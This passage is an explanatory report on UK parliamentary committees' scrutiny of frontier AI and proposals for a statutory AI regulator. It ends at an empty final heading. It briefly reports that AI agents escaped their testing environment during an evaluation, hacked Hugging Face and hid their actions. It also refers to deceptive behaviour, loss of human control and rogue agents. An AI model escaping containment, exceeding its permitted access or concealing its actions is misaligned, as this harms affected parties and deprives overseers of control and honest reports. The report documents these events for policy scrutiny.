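# Parliamentary scrutiny of frontier AI governance and proposals for an AI regulator

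## What is a parliamentary inquiry, and what does it examine in frontier AI?

A parliamentary inquiry is an investigation by a group of legislators into a subject or a government department. It usually ends in a report, whose recommendations the government must answer but need not follow. In autumn 2026, two UK parliamentary committees published reports calling for an AI law and a statutory regulator, a body with legal powers to enforce that law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which describes a different kind of regulator, on 18 November. The UK has no general AI law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Rough's October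 briefing for the House of Commons Library, *AI safety* (2026), found that the Labour government had introduced no legislation to do so.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now. Frontier models can do many kinds of work, such as drafting contracts and writing software, so a program that only scores loan applications falls outside the term, however much harm it does.

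The JCHR asked whether existing law protects people's rights when anyone uses AI of any sort, and its evidence ranged from face recognition in public places to the profiling of prisoners. The BIST Committee started from the models and the companies that make them. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported before the 13 October hearing that the committee planned to ask whether developers should have to submit models to independent testing before release. The committee also wanted to know whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI systems and loss of human control. These questions had become practical over the summer. Rough recounts that, during an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging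 Face and took steps to hide what they were doing.

### From terms of reference to debate

Select committees are cross-party committees that investigate subjects they choose themselves. A committee opens an inquiry by publishing terms of reference, the questions it wants answered, and inviting written evidence by a deadline. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) launched its AI inquiry in July 2025 and took submissions until 5 September, according to the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It received more than 70 submissions and then held ten hearings, with Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, as its specialist adviser. Google gave evidence in January 2026 and three regulators in early February. Meta and Microsoft appeared on 25 February, followed that afternoon by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Committees tend to question ministers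 last so that members can put other witnesses' evidence to them. In July 2026, ministers also made up the final panel in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), part of a separate inquiry.

The members then have to agree a text. The chair presents a draft, members can propose amendments and vote on them, and the formal minutes record the result. Labour holds seven of the eleven seats on the BIST Committee and six of the twelve on the JCHR, so it ordinarily takes Labour votes to agree a report that calls on Labour ministers to legislate. This gives such a report some weight.

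The JCHR agreed its report on 9 September 2026, about fourteen months after its inquiry began. That is slow for this subject, and the last hearing listed on the inquiry's page took place months before the summer's incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee moved much faster. It opened its inquiry into AI safety on 13 October and agreed a report four weeks later, on 10 November, helped by testimony it had already collected on AI and the workforce. It has also dropped the usual single call for written evidence. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry will stay open after each report, each strand of work will have its own questions, and the committee will track whether anyone has acted on its recommendations.

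The government owes a written reply to a committee's report, by convention within two months of publication. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, applied that deadline to the JCHR report, and Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, gave the date as 14 November 2026. For the BIST Committee's report, the two months end on 18 January 2027. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, because it is only a convention.

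Even when the government replies to a committee, its response can be mixed. Another Commons committee published a report on digital government in June 2026. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), published in October, assesses the government's response. Ministers agreed to write a strategy to counter dependence on single suppliers. They declined to name the departments with poor data practices and did not engage with the proposal for a chief digital officer at the top civil service grade. A committee sometimes gets a second response, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did on small business strategy.

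The last step takes place in the House of Commons chamber. A committee chair can make a statement to MPs within ten sitting days of publishing a report or announcing an inquiry. The limit was five days until 28 April 2026, when the Commons doubled it without a vote (TheyWorkForYou, *Select Committees*, 2026). MPs may also debate a report, but no rule requires them to vote on its recommendations.

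### What a committee can compel

Committees have broad formal powers to gather evidence. The JCHR can require people to submit written evidence and documents, and it can examine witnesses. The Commons departmental committees, each of which shadows a ministry, have the power to "send for persons, papers and records", which the House delegates to them. Hannah White, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that a committee can compel witnesses within the UK, but not members of either House or the Crown, which includes ministers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham therefore attended voluntarily when he took questions about AI on 30 November 2026 from the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees.

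A committee can order witnesses to attend only if they are within the UK. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China. A committee can therefore summon an executive who works in London, but not a chief executive in San Francisco.

Enforcement is weaker still. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* describes the case of Dominic Cummings, former director of the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. He declined an invitation to give evidence to a Commons committee investigating "fake news", then did not comply with a formal order to attend. The sanction in such cases is a reprimand. In 2016, the House admonished two people who had deliberately misled a committee.

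The Committee of Privileges, which deals with contempts of the House, has since proposed a stronger measure. According to Equally Ours' *Committee of Privileges report*, its draft bill would make ignoring a summons a criminal offence, punishable by a fine or imprisonment. The bill would not apply to ministers or peers, or force witnesses who attend to answer questions, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In theory, witnesses cannot refuse to give Parliament information because it is a trade secret, but *Obtaining information from an overmighty subject* describes a more complicated practice.

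A select committee cannot change the law. In the Commons, bills are usually amended by public bill committees, temporary groups of MPs who examine a bill clause by clause and vote on changes before the whole House decides. In October 2026 the BIST Committee said it would assess the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the evidence it was hearing. It can criticise the bill in a report, but it cannot amend it. In the US Congress and the European Parliament, a single committee can both question a company and amend the bill that would regulate it.

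### Who governs frontier AI in the UK

With no general law in place, the company that makes a frontier model makes most of the decisions about it. The large developers have their own policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and which tests a model must pass before release. They told the BIST Committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But the thresholds differ between companies, and each company judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the evidence summarised in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

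The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new models for harmful capabilities before and after release. It is large for a body of its kind. Its American counterpart has a yearly budget of about $10 million, an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In February 2025, ministers renamed the institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Discrimination, one of the JCHR's main concerns, is therefore largely outside its remit.

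AISI still relies on developers' agreement to test their models. MPs were already worried in 2024 by reports that some companies had not given the institute access before release, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued after his appearance before the Liaison Committee, Burnham asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

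Everything else comes under the sectoral approach, in which existing regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office handles AI that processes personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, handles online platforms. This approach suits a general-purpose model less well than a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's credit model, where the field is obvious. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it, and some of the dangers that concern the BIST Committee arise earlier, while the developer is still training and testing the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found a related weakness, which is that many regulators each cover part of the subject and no single body co-ordinates them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly against illegal AI-generated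 content, but Rough writes that they had not used it by October.

### What makes a body a regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that "AISI is not a regulator". Breaking regulation down into the five functions below makes this easier to see. Not every regulator has all five, so two people who both call for "an AI regulator" may want quite different things.

| Function | What a regulator with this power can do | AISI's position |
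|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Require developers to hand over models, test results and incident reports | Sees what developers agree to share |
| Set rules | Impose requirements that bind every developer | Publishes research and advice, which bind nobody |
| Approve | Keep a model off the market until it has cleared it | Tests some models before release, but its consent is not needed |
| Stop | Order a halt to training, or the withdrawal of a model | No power |
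| Punish | Fine a company, or sanction it in some other way | No power |

AISI has a voluntary version of the first function, and its expertise could inform the second. Suppose it tests a model a week before launch and concludes that the model would give real help to someone planning a cyber-attack, while the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. AISI can tell the developer its conclusion and warn ministers, but if the developer launches anyway, no frontier AI law allows AISI to delay the release. The BIST Committee has this kind of case in mind when it says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Cooperation also does not guarantee that AISI sees the model at all, or hears about an accident during training.

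### Which committee covers AI

Commons departmental committees mirror the government's departments, so they change when a prime minister reorganises those departments. Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) scrutinised it. In July, Burnham announced the break-up of DSIT in one of his first moves as prime minister. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that DSIT's work went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the culture department and the Cabinet Office.

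The committees changed two months later. On 13 September, Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the Commons would amend its standing orders on 14 September, the day the JCHR published its report. The Business and Trade Committee would become the BIST Committee and shadow the enlarged department. SITC would become the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, as it had before DSIT was created in 2023. By October both were at work under their new names. The transfer was administrative, made because SITC's department no longer existed. The BIST Committee already had some experience of the subject, having taken evidence on AI and the workforce since at least April under the same chair, Liam Byrne.

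The division between committees is less clean in practice than in the standing orders. SITC's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that the reorganisation risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas". SITC's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) shows that the committee questioned outside experts about the reorganisation on 15 September, with AI policy and a new AI taskforce on the agenda. The JCHR does not shadow a department and can take up AI wherever it affects human rights. The House of Lords has set up its own committees on AI and on AI weapons. Under the rulebook published by UK Parliament, a Lords committee appointed for a single subject ceases to exist once it has reported, so it cannot itself pursue the government's reply. SITC, which has now lost responsibility for AI, ran the Commons' own broad inquiry into AI governance from October 2022 to May 2024.

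## Why did British committees at first decline to call for an AI regulator?

Between April 2018 and May 2024, two committee reports from the House of Lords and two from the Commons considered how the UK should govern AI. All four left the job to existing regulators rather than proposing a new body with general responsibility for AI. In 2018 the argument was that existing regulators understood their own fields best. In 2023 the main argument was that a new body would take too long to set up. By 2024 committees in both Houses were attaching conditions to the sectoral approach, some of which would have needed new law.

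### The Lords report of 2018

In April 2018, a temporary Lords committee on AI reported on whether the UK was "ready, willing and able" and saw no need to create an AI regulator. *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a 181-page report with a strong emphasis on ethics. The members wanted schools to teach AI and people to have more control over their personal data, and they worried that a few technology giants would monopolise the field.

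According to another law firm, Cooley (2018), the committee thought blanket regulation of AI inappropriate, at least for the time being, because sector regulators were best placed to judge how any new rule would affect their sectors. Cooley was not neutral, since it had submitted evidence to the inquiry and welcomed the result.

The argument for leaving AI to existing regulators was a good one in 2018, when most systems in use did one job. A financial regulator already had some idea of what unfair lending looked like, and a new AI regulator would have had to learn it. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until four and a half years after the Lords reported.

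The Committee on Standards in Public Life reached a similar view in 2020. It is a public body that advises the government, not a parliamentary committee.

### Twelve challenges and a short bill

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. It examined AI's effects on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate AI, and the government's proposals for doing so. After receiving more than 100 written submissions and hearing from 24 people, it published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023.

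The government's white paper, published that March, proposed five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would work out what each principle meant in their own sectors, and a central team in government would monitor risks and look for gaps. The principles would have no legal force at first, but ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed.

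SITC accepted this as "a sensible starting point" because new regulatory bodies take time to establish. That differs from the Lords' reason in 2018 and is a weaker argument against a new regulator. The delay justifies starting with existing regulators, but it is also a reason to begin setting up a new one. The committee qualified its acceptance with the words "at least initially". It added that the problems it had found might need stronger central co-ordination, and it asked ministers to check whether any regulator lacked the powers to apply the principles.

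Those problems were the "twelve challenges of AI governance", which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) said any system of AI governance had to address. Nine months later, in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee offered a provisional answer to each, which it called a "starter for ten".

| Challenge | Problem described in 2023 | Main answer suggested in 2024 |
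|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable | Independent testing before use; routine publication of figures on bias |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want | Guidance from sector regulators, which could prohibit a tool that breaks the rules |
| Misrepresentation | AI can fabricate a person's words or behaviour | A criminal offence for sexual deepfakes; penalties for platforms slow to remove election deepfakes |
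| Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets that powerful AI needs | Competition enforcement; a national data bank |
| Access to compute | Few organisations can afford the computing power | Clear terms of access to public supercomputers |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain why they produce a result | Test the outputs, and accept that full explanation is impossible |
| Open source | Open code helps innovation; closed code may concentrate market power but makes harm easier to regulate | A market with room for both |
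| Copyright | Some models use other people's content | A licensing framework, in all likelihood with a new authority to run it |
| Liability | The law must settle who pays when a third party does harm with a model | Guidance on existing law, and new statute where appropriate |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | A review of future skills; retraining |
| International co-ordination | The technology is global | Dialogue between countries, without a global regime |
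| Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life | Do not ignore it, but concentrate on the here and now |

Copyright is the only row where the committee expected a new public authority. Most of the other rows concern AI of any kind, such as recruitment tools and face-recognition cameras, and a sector regulator is often the obvious choice for these. The dangers that the BIST Committee put first in 2026 fall almost entirely under the last row. A committee that treats frontier risk as one of twelve problems has less reason to want a regulator for frontier models.

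SITC did want legislation quickly. It asked the government to include "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would list the government's bills for the coming year. This modest bill would have left the sectoral approach in place and contained, at a minimum, the "due regard" duty that ministers had already said they might introduce.

SITC urged haste partly because of the electoral calendar. This would be the last session before a general election, and the committee calculated that if the government missed it, a law probably could not be enacted until late 2025. By then, companies everywhere, including in the UK, might have adopted the EU's AI Act as their standard. Conservatives held six of the committee's eleven seats, including the chair, Greg Clark, so the call for haste came largely from the government's own MPs. The late 2025 estimate proved optimistic,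 as the UK still had no general AI law a year after that date.

The interim report also compared AI with earlier technologies. Social media had spread for some 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms, and in 2023 the Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament. SITC cited the UK's handling of human fertilisation and embryology after the Warnock Report of 1984 as an example of a country doing better. That example supports going further than the report's recommendations, because Parliament gave the field its own statutory regulator, but the committee did not take up this part of it.

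### The Lords on language models

In the summer of 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into a narrower subject, the large language models behind chatbots. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry asked what had to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the models' opportunities and risks. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reported in February 2024. In the Lords debate printed in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a speaker recalled that most witnesses thought the UK should take its own approach, more flexible than the EU's.

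The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) supported the government's overall approach but criticised its slow implementation. It said ministers were relying on sector regulators but "being too slow to give them the tools". The committee wanted some of those regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, and it wanted a legal review of who is liable when a model causes harm. Its first priority was to develop accredited standards and common methods of auditing models, which regulators would need for effective oversight.

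Two of the committee's warnings counted against a regulator devoted to frontier AI. It thought that ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and that this harmed British companies and universities and work on nearer risks such as fraud and cyber-attacks. It judged a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, unlikely within three years, but it could not rule one out and noted that there were no agreed warning signs. It said that fears for human survival were exaggerated. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, told Research Live (2024) that the country should not miss opportunities because of caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

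The other warning was about regulatory capture, which happens when a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. The committee saw developers who publish their models for anyone to download and developers who keep them closed each lobbying for rules that would suit them. An expensive licensing requirement may put a start-up out of business but only inconvenience a company with a large legal department. SITC had made a similar point in 2023, saying that businesses with an advantageous position sometimes defend it through regulation. The Lords asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to tighten governance and transparency in the science department and AISI. Computer Weekly reported that Stowell pressed the point again after ministers had replied.

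Capture is a real danger for any AI regulator because so many of the experts work inside the companies, but that is not clearly an argument against having one. AISI had no regulatory powers in 2024, and the Lords still thought it needed protection from the industry. It had recruited from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it depended on developers' goodwill to see their models. A regulator that could require access to models would have at least one less reason to keep developers happy.

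The same committee was tougher on testing than SITC had been. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and wrote that "relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve". It worried that the government would be unable to respond if a dangerous capability appeared suddenly. Somebody must have the legal power to require a mandatory test, so the peers who were least convinced by warnings of extinction had asked for part of what the BIST Committee would later want from a regulator.

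### Ready to legislate

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and published it five days later. The King's Speech it had hoped to influence had not included an AI bill, and the members addressed their conclusions to the next government.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) described the case for AI-specific legislation as a key question for its inquiry. It concluded that the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Ministers had already said something similar, but SITC wanted a way to tell whether those measures were falling short. It asked the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's measured performance or the computing power used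 to train it, and to lay a review before Parliament every three months assessing whether the triggers had been met.

This demand is less urgent than the one made in 2023, but it is stricter in one respect. Ministers can put off AI legislation indefinitely, but that is harder when they must justify the delay four times a year against published criteria, some of them numerical.

The committee stayed with the sectoral approach partly because it saw drawbacks in both the US and EU alternatives. President Biden's 2023 executive order mainly bound federal bodies and left much to developers' voluntary commitments, while critics found the EU's AI Act prescriptive and expected member states to apply it unevenly. The committee considered the UK entitled to its own approach, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as less cautious than the EU's but more willing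 to address risks than that of the US.

Some of the answers in the table do not fit easily with this. SITC wanted the government and regulators to require independent tests before anyone deployed an AI tool, and wanted developers to disclose bias in their models routinely, much as employers disclose pay gaps. It suggested a levy on the industry to help pay for regulators' work on AI. Sector regulators could do some of this under existing law, but a duty on every developer would probably need a statute. The committee had left open who would enforce that duty.

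### What the case took for granted

The case against a new regulator depended on four assumptions. One was that law written early becomes outdated. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motorcar waving a red flag. techUK, a trade body, made a similar complaint to SITC about the EU's draft act, which it said relied on a static list of high-risk uses. But in the same paragraph as its Red Flag example, the Lords committee also gave an example of law that came late. Seatbelts date from 1885, and British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. SITC made the same point about social media, over a shorter period. The committees thus saw risks in legislating both early and late, which is reasonable but gives ministers no way to decide when to act.

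The committees had much stronger doubts about the assumption that existing regulators know their sectors well enough to handle AI in them. The white paper itself had acknowledged that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise. Four of the main regulators, including Ofcom, told SITC that they were well placed to respond. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, also said that the Treasury had kept Ofcom's budget cap flat in cash terms for years, and that Ofcom would need new resources to do more on AI.

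In February 2024 the government offered £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee calculated that splitting this among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, or a little over £700,000. The committee called the total "clearly insufficient". The comparison with Microsoft's sales is more rhetorical than a measure of what regulators need, but £700,000 would not hire many people with the skills to work at such a company.

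A general-purpose model can also fall under several regulators at once, and SITC expected this to confuse businesses, consumers and the regulators themselves. It wanted the government's planned steering committee to have the power to direct regulators where their remits overlapped, while respecting their independence. SITC did not explain how a committee that included government representatives could do both. By May 2024 there was no time left before the election to give any regulator new powers, even if the government's review of gaps found that one needed them.

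The committees had also begun to doubt that developers would cooperate. The Lords expressed this most plainly with the word "naïve", and SITC was troubled by reports that some companies were withholding unreleased models from AISI. Emran Mian, a senior official, had told SITC that the government wanted to run its own evaluations because companies were under commercial pressure to get to market, and because of the old problem of "companies marking their own homework". He was arguing for AISI's voluntary testing, but his reasons support compulsory testing at least as well, since a company in a hurry has the most reason to decline a voluntary test.

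The committees were least critical of the assumption that harm arises when somebody uses AI, and so is a matter for the regulator of the sector where they use it. The white paper had proposed to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". SITC's interim report described AI as "akin to other technologies", in that people instruct a tool and then use what it produces. It warned readers against imagining machines capable of independent decisions. On that view, a model stored on a developer's servers but not in use is not a regulator's concern.

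By 2024 the committees had begun to consider the risks of the models themselves. The Lords committee wanted the riskiest ones tested, and SITC's final report noted that AISI would look for systems able to copy themselves or deceive people. Neither committee went on to ask who should have authority over a model before anyone deploys it. The incident at Hugging Face in 2026 began inside a developer's own evaluation and involved no bank, hospital or broadcaster, so a larger budget for the financial regulator or Ofcom would not have prevented it.

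## How do committees obtain evidence from AI developers and officials?

Most of the people who understand an event like the attack on Hugging Face work for AI developers. A parliamentary committee can write to people, question them in public and compare their answers, but it has no laboratory and no right to inspect a model. The BIST Committee did all of this within three weeks, ending with a hearing on 13 October 2026.

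On 22 September, the committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to the hearing. Each company had a week to say whether it would attend, and LBC reported that the committee also wanted written answers in advance. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), the letters contained ten questions on subjects such as AISI's access to models and training data. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) includes sample questions, one of which is about what prevents competition between companies or countries from causing a race to the bottom in safety. Sending questions early gives a company time to look up the answers, so its representative has less excuse for not knowing them at the hearing.

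All four companies sent someone. The committee did not hear them first, though.

### The former employees

MPs asked the opening panel, four people who had left OpenAI or Anthropic, whether AI was developing faster than its safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the industry's tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high", according to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He also said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that OpenAI had blocked the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, who had also worked at OpenAI, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

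Adler conceded that he had left OpenAI in late 2024 and that its culture might have changed since. Kokotajlo also left in 2024, so neither could say from experience how the company had handled the agents in July 2026. Their evidence is good on how OpenAI treated worried employees but much weaker on how it tests models now.

The panel also included nobody who had worked at Google DeepMind or Meta, the two companies that proved least willing to endorse binding rules. But Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had testified to New York City Council eight days earlier, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

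### The companies

The committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies immediately, and also asked whether AI safety now needed a basis in law. Infobae reported four different answers. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that voluntary commitments were not enough and that rules should be compulsory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious. He wanted some elements to be compulsory, starting with incident reporting, and supported an international convention. When MPs asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta was pleased that the UK already had sector regulators and was not starting from scratch.

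Larter's reply does not settle the question, because standards can be voluntary or required by law. Sherman's reply is easier to read as a preference for the sectoral approach.

MPs also asked what a company would do if the intelligence agencies or AISI warned it that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would investigate at once and could stop training the model or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of the agencies produced convincing evidence. But according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, both added that a developer does not always control a model that another company hosts. Another gap in the promise is that the developer decides whether the evidence is convincing.

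Duff Gordon's main evidence of good conduct was that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. "We found it didn't refuse enough", he told MPs, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He added that its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, had not progressed enough. Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is some evidence of good conduct, but MPs had no way to find out how bad the test results were, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with results nearly as poor. They were also unable to check Booth-Smith's statement that Anthropic thinks its released models are safe. He was more forthcoming about what the technology can do. Anthropic's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and he accepted that models might help people to create biological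 or chemical weapons.

### The officials

The last panel of the day consisted of AISI and senior civil servants. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous. He told MPs that it does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

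None of this evidence was secret, but it was useful because a minister who later claims that the existing arrangements are adequate will have to address the testimony of the officials who run them. The officials could not tell MPs what would replace those arrangements. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, they admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. Civil servants speak for ministers and cannot announce a policy that ministers have not agreed, so more questions would probably not have produced a better answer.

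### How the human rights committee did it

The JCHR worked in a different order, questioning academics and lawyers in late 2025 and companies in early 2026. On 17 December 2025 it heard two panels. The transcripts of both are uncorrected, meaning the witnesses had not yet had a chance to amend them. The first panel was made up of Louise Hooper, a barrister, and lawyers and policy specialists from the Law Society and the law reform charity JUSTICE. The second was two American professors, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy.

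At the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Lawrence asked Professors Mollick and Yampolskiy whether big technology companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, and both said no. Mollick, who studies AI in work and education, thought that companies pursuing growth would not regulate themselves usefully, and that they could not foresee the effects of such a general technology even if they wanted to. The people behind ChatGPT had told him they had no idea it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, argued that good intentions were irrelevant because the companies did not know how to control what they were making. He said none of them had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control a superintelligent system.

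Outsiders like these are free to criticise, and members could check Yampolskiy's claim about publications without the companies' help. But neither professor could tell the committee what a particular developer had found in its own tests. The JCHR mostly wanted to know what the law should be, and its witnesses were well suited to that question.

In its last session, in February 2026, the JCHR asked Meta and Microsoft about misinformation, accountability, child safety, existential risk and British sovereignty over AI. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that both companies favoured more consistent standards between countries and praised the government's plan for AI. Meta's witness was Rob Sherman, who appeared before the BIST Committee eight months later. The JCHR put it to him that anonymous posting was becoming the main way people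 post in Facebook groups. He answered that Facebook checks identity against government photo ID, that the groups let people share sensitive information, and that readers should think about where information comes from. Computer Weekly noted that he had not accounted for Facebook's own part in spreading misinformation.

The JCHR left two months between sessions, which gave members time to read, and its chair, Lord Alton, used the gap to ask the lawyers for further detail in writing. The other committee heard critics and companies on consecutive panels, which gave the companies less time to prepare their replies but left MPs no time to check them.

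### What members cannot find out

Witnesses to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came voluntarily, and the companies chose whom to send. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent their heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who deal with governments, rather than the people who run their safety tests. MPs could not have compelled Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, to attend, because he is a peer. The committee did not invite any Chinese developers, though in its November report it described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

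A power to compel witnesses would help committees, but only to a limited extent. At New York City Council's hearing on 5 October 2026, company representatives testified under oath. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city issued it a subpoena. Even a witness under oath may not know the answer. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Asked about this, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, according to Dugan. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, a claim the council could neither confirm nor disprove.

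Companies also cite commercial secrecy. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights not to be "hoodwinked" by this. She thought the public did not need to know trade secrets, only that a company was using AI, what it was putting into the system, and that it was testing the results for breaches of human rights. She also pointed out that courts already handle confidential business information in separate hearings. Her argument is persuasive for a recruitment tool or a benefits system, but it is harder to apply to frontier models, because some of the most important test results are dangerous as well as commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen should stay confidential whoever owns it. A committee can hear such evidence in private, but then it cannot show the public why it reached its conclusions.

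Contracts can silence the people best placed to contradict a company. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They are campaigning for a new American law because, they argue, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 protects evidence to Parliament by preventing British courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings, but it does not bind an American court in a dispute about shares in an American company. MPs therefore hear from people willing to risk such losses, and cannot know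 how many others signed such promises and kept quiet.

Members may not know enough to recognise an evasive answer. Lord Alton said in December that "many of us struggle to keep up" with AI. His colleague Sir Desmond Swayne, who had read the introduction to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, asked the professors how worried they were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and Mollick said four or five. It is hard to know how a legislator should use those numbers, and Mollick gave the committee a reason to be cautious about expert forecasts. In 2022 leading forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and two companies' systems did so in 2025.

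A specialist adviser helps with this problem by suggesting questions and explaining the answers, as Karen Yeung could for the JCHR. But an adviser cannot let members examine a model. The nearest substitute is to question AISI, which can only report on models it has seen. This limit became a practical problem in September 2026, the month the BIST Committee sent its invitations. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. Then, on 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched further models which, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked them not to share with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this second episode. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* describes both.

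### Whether hearings are theatre

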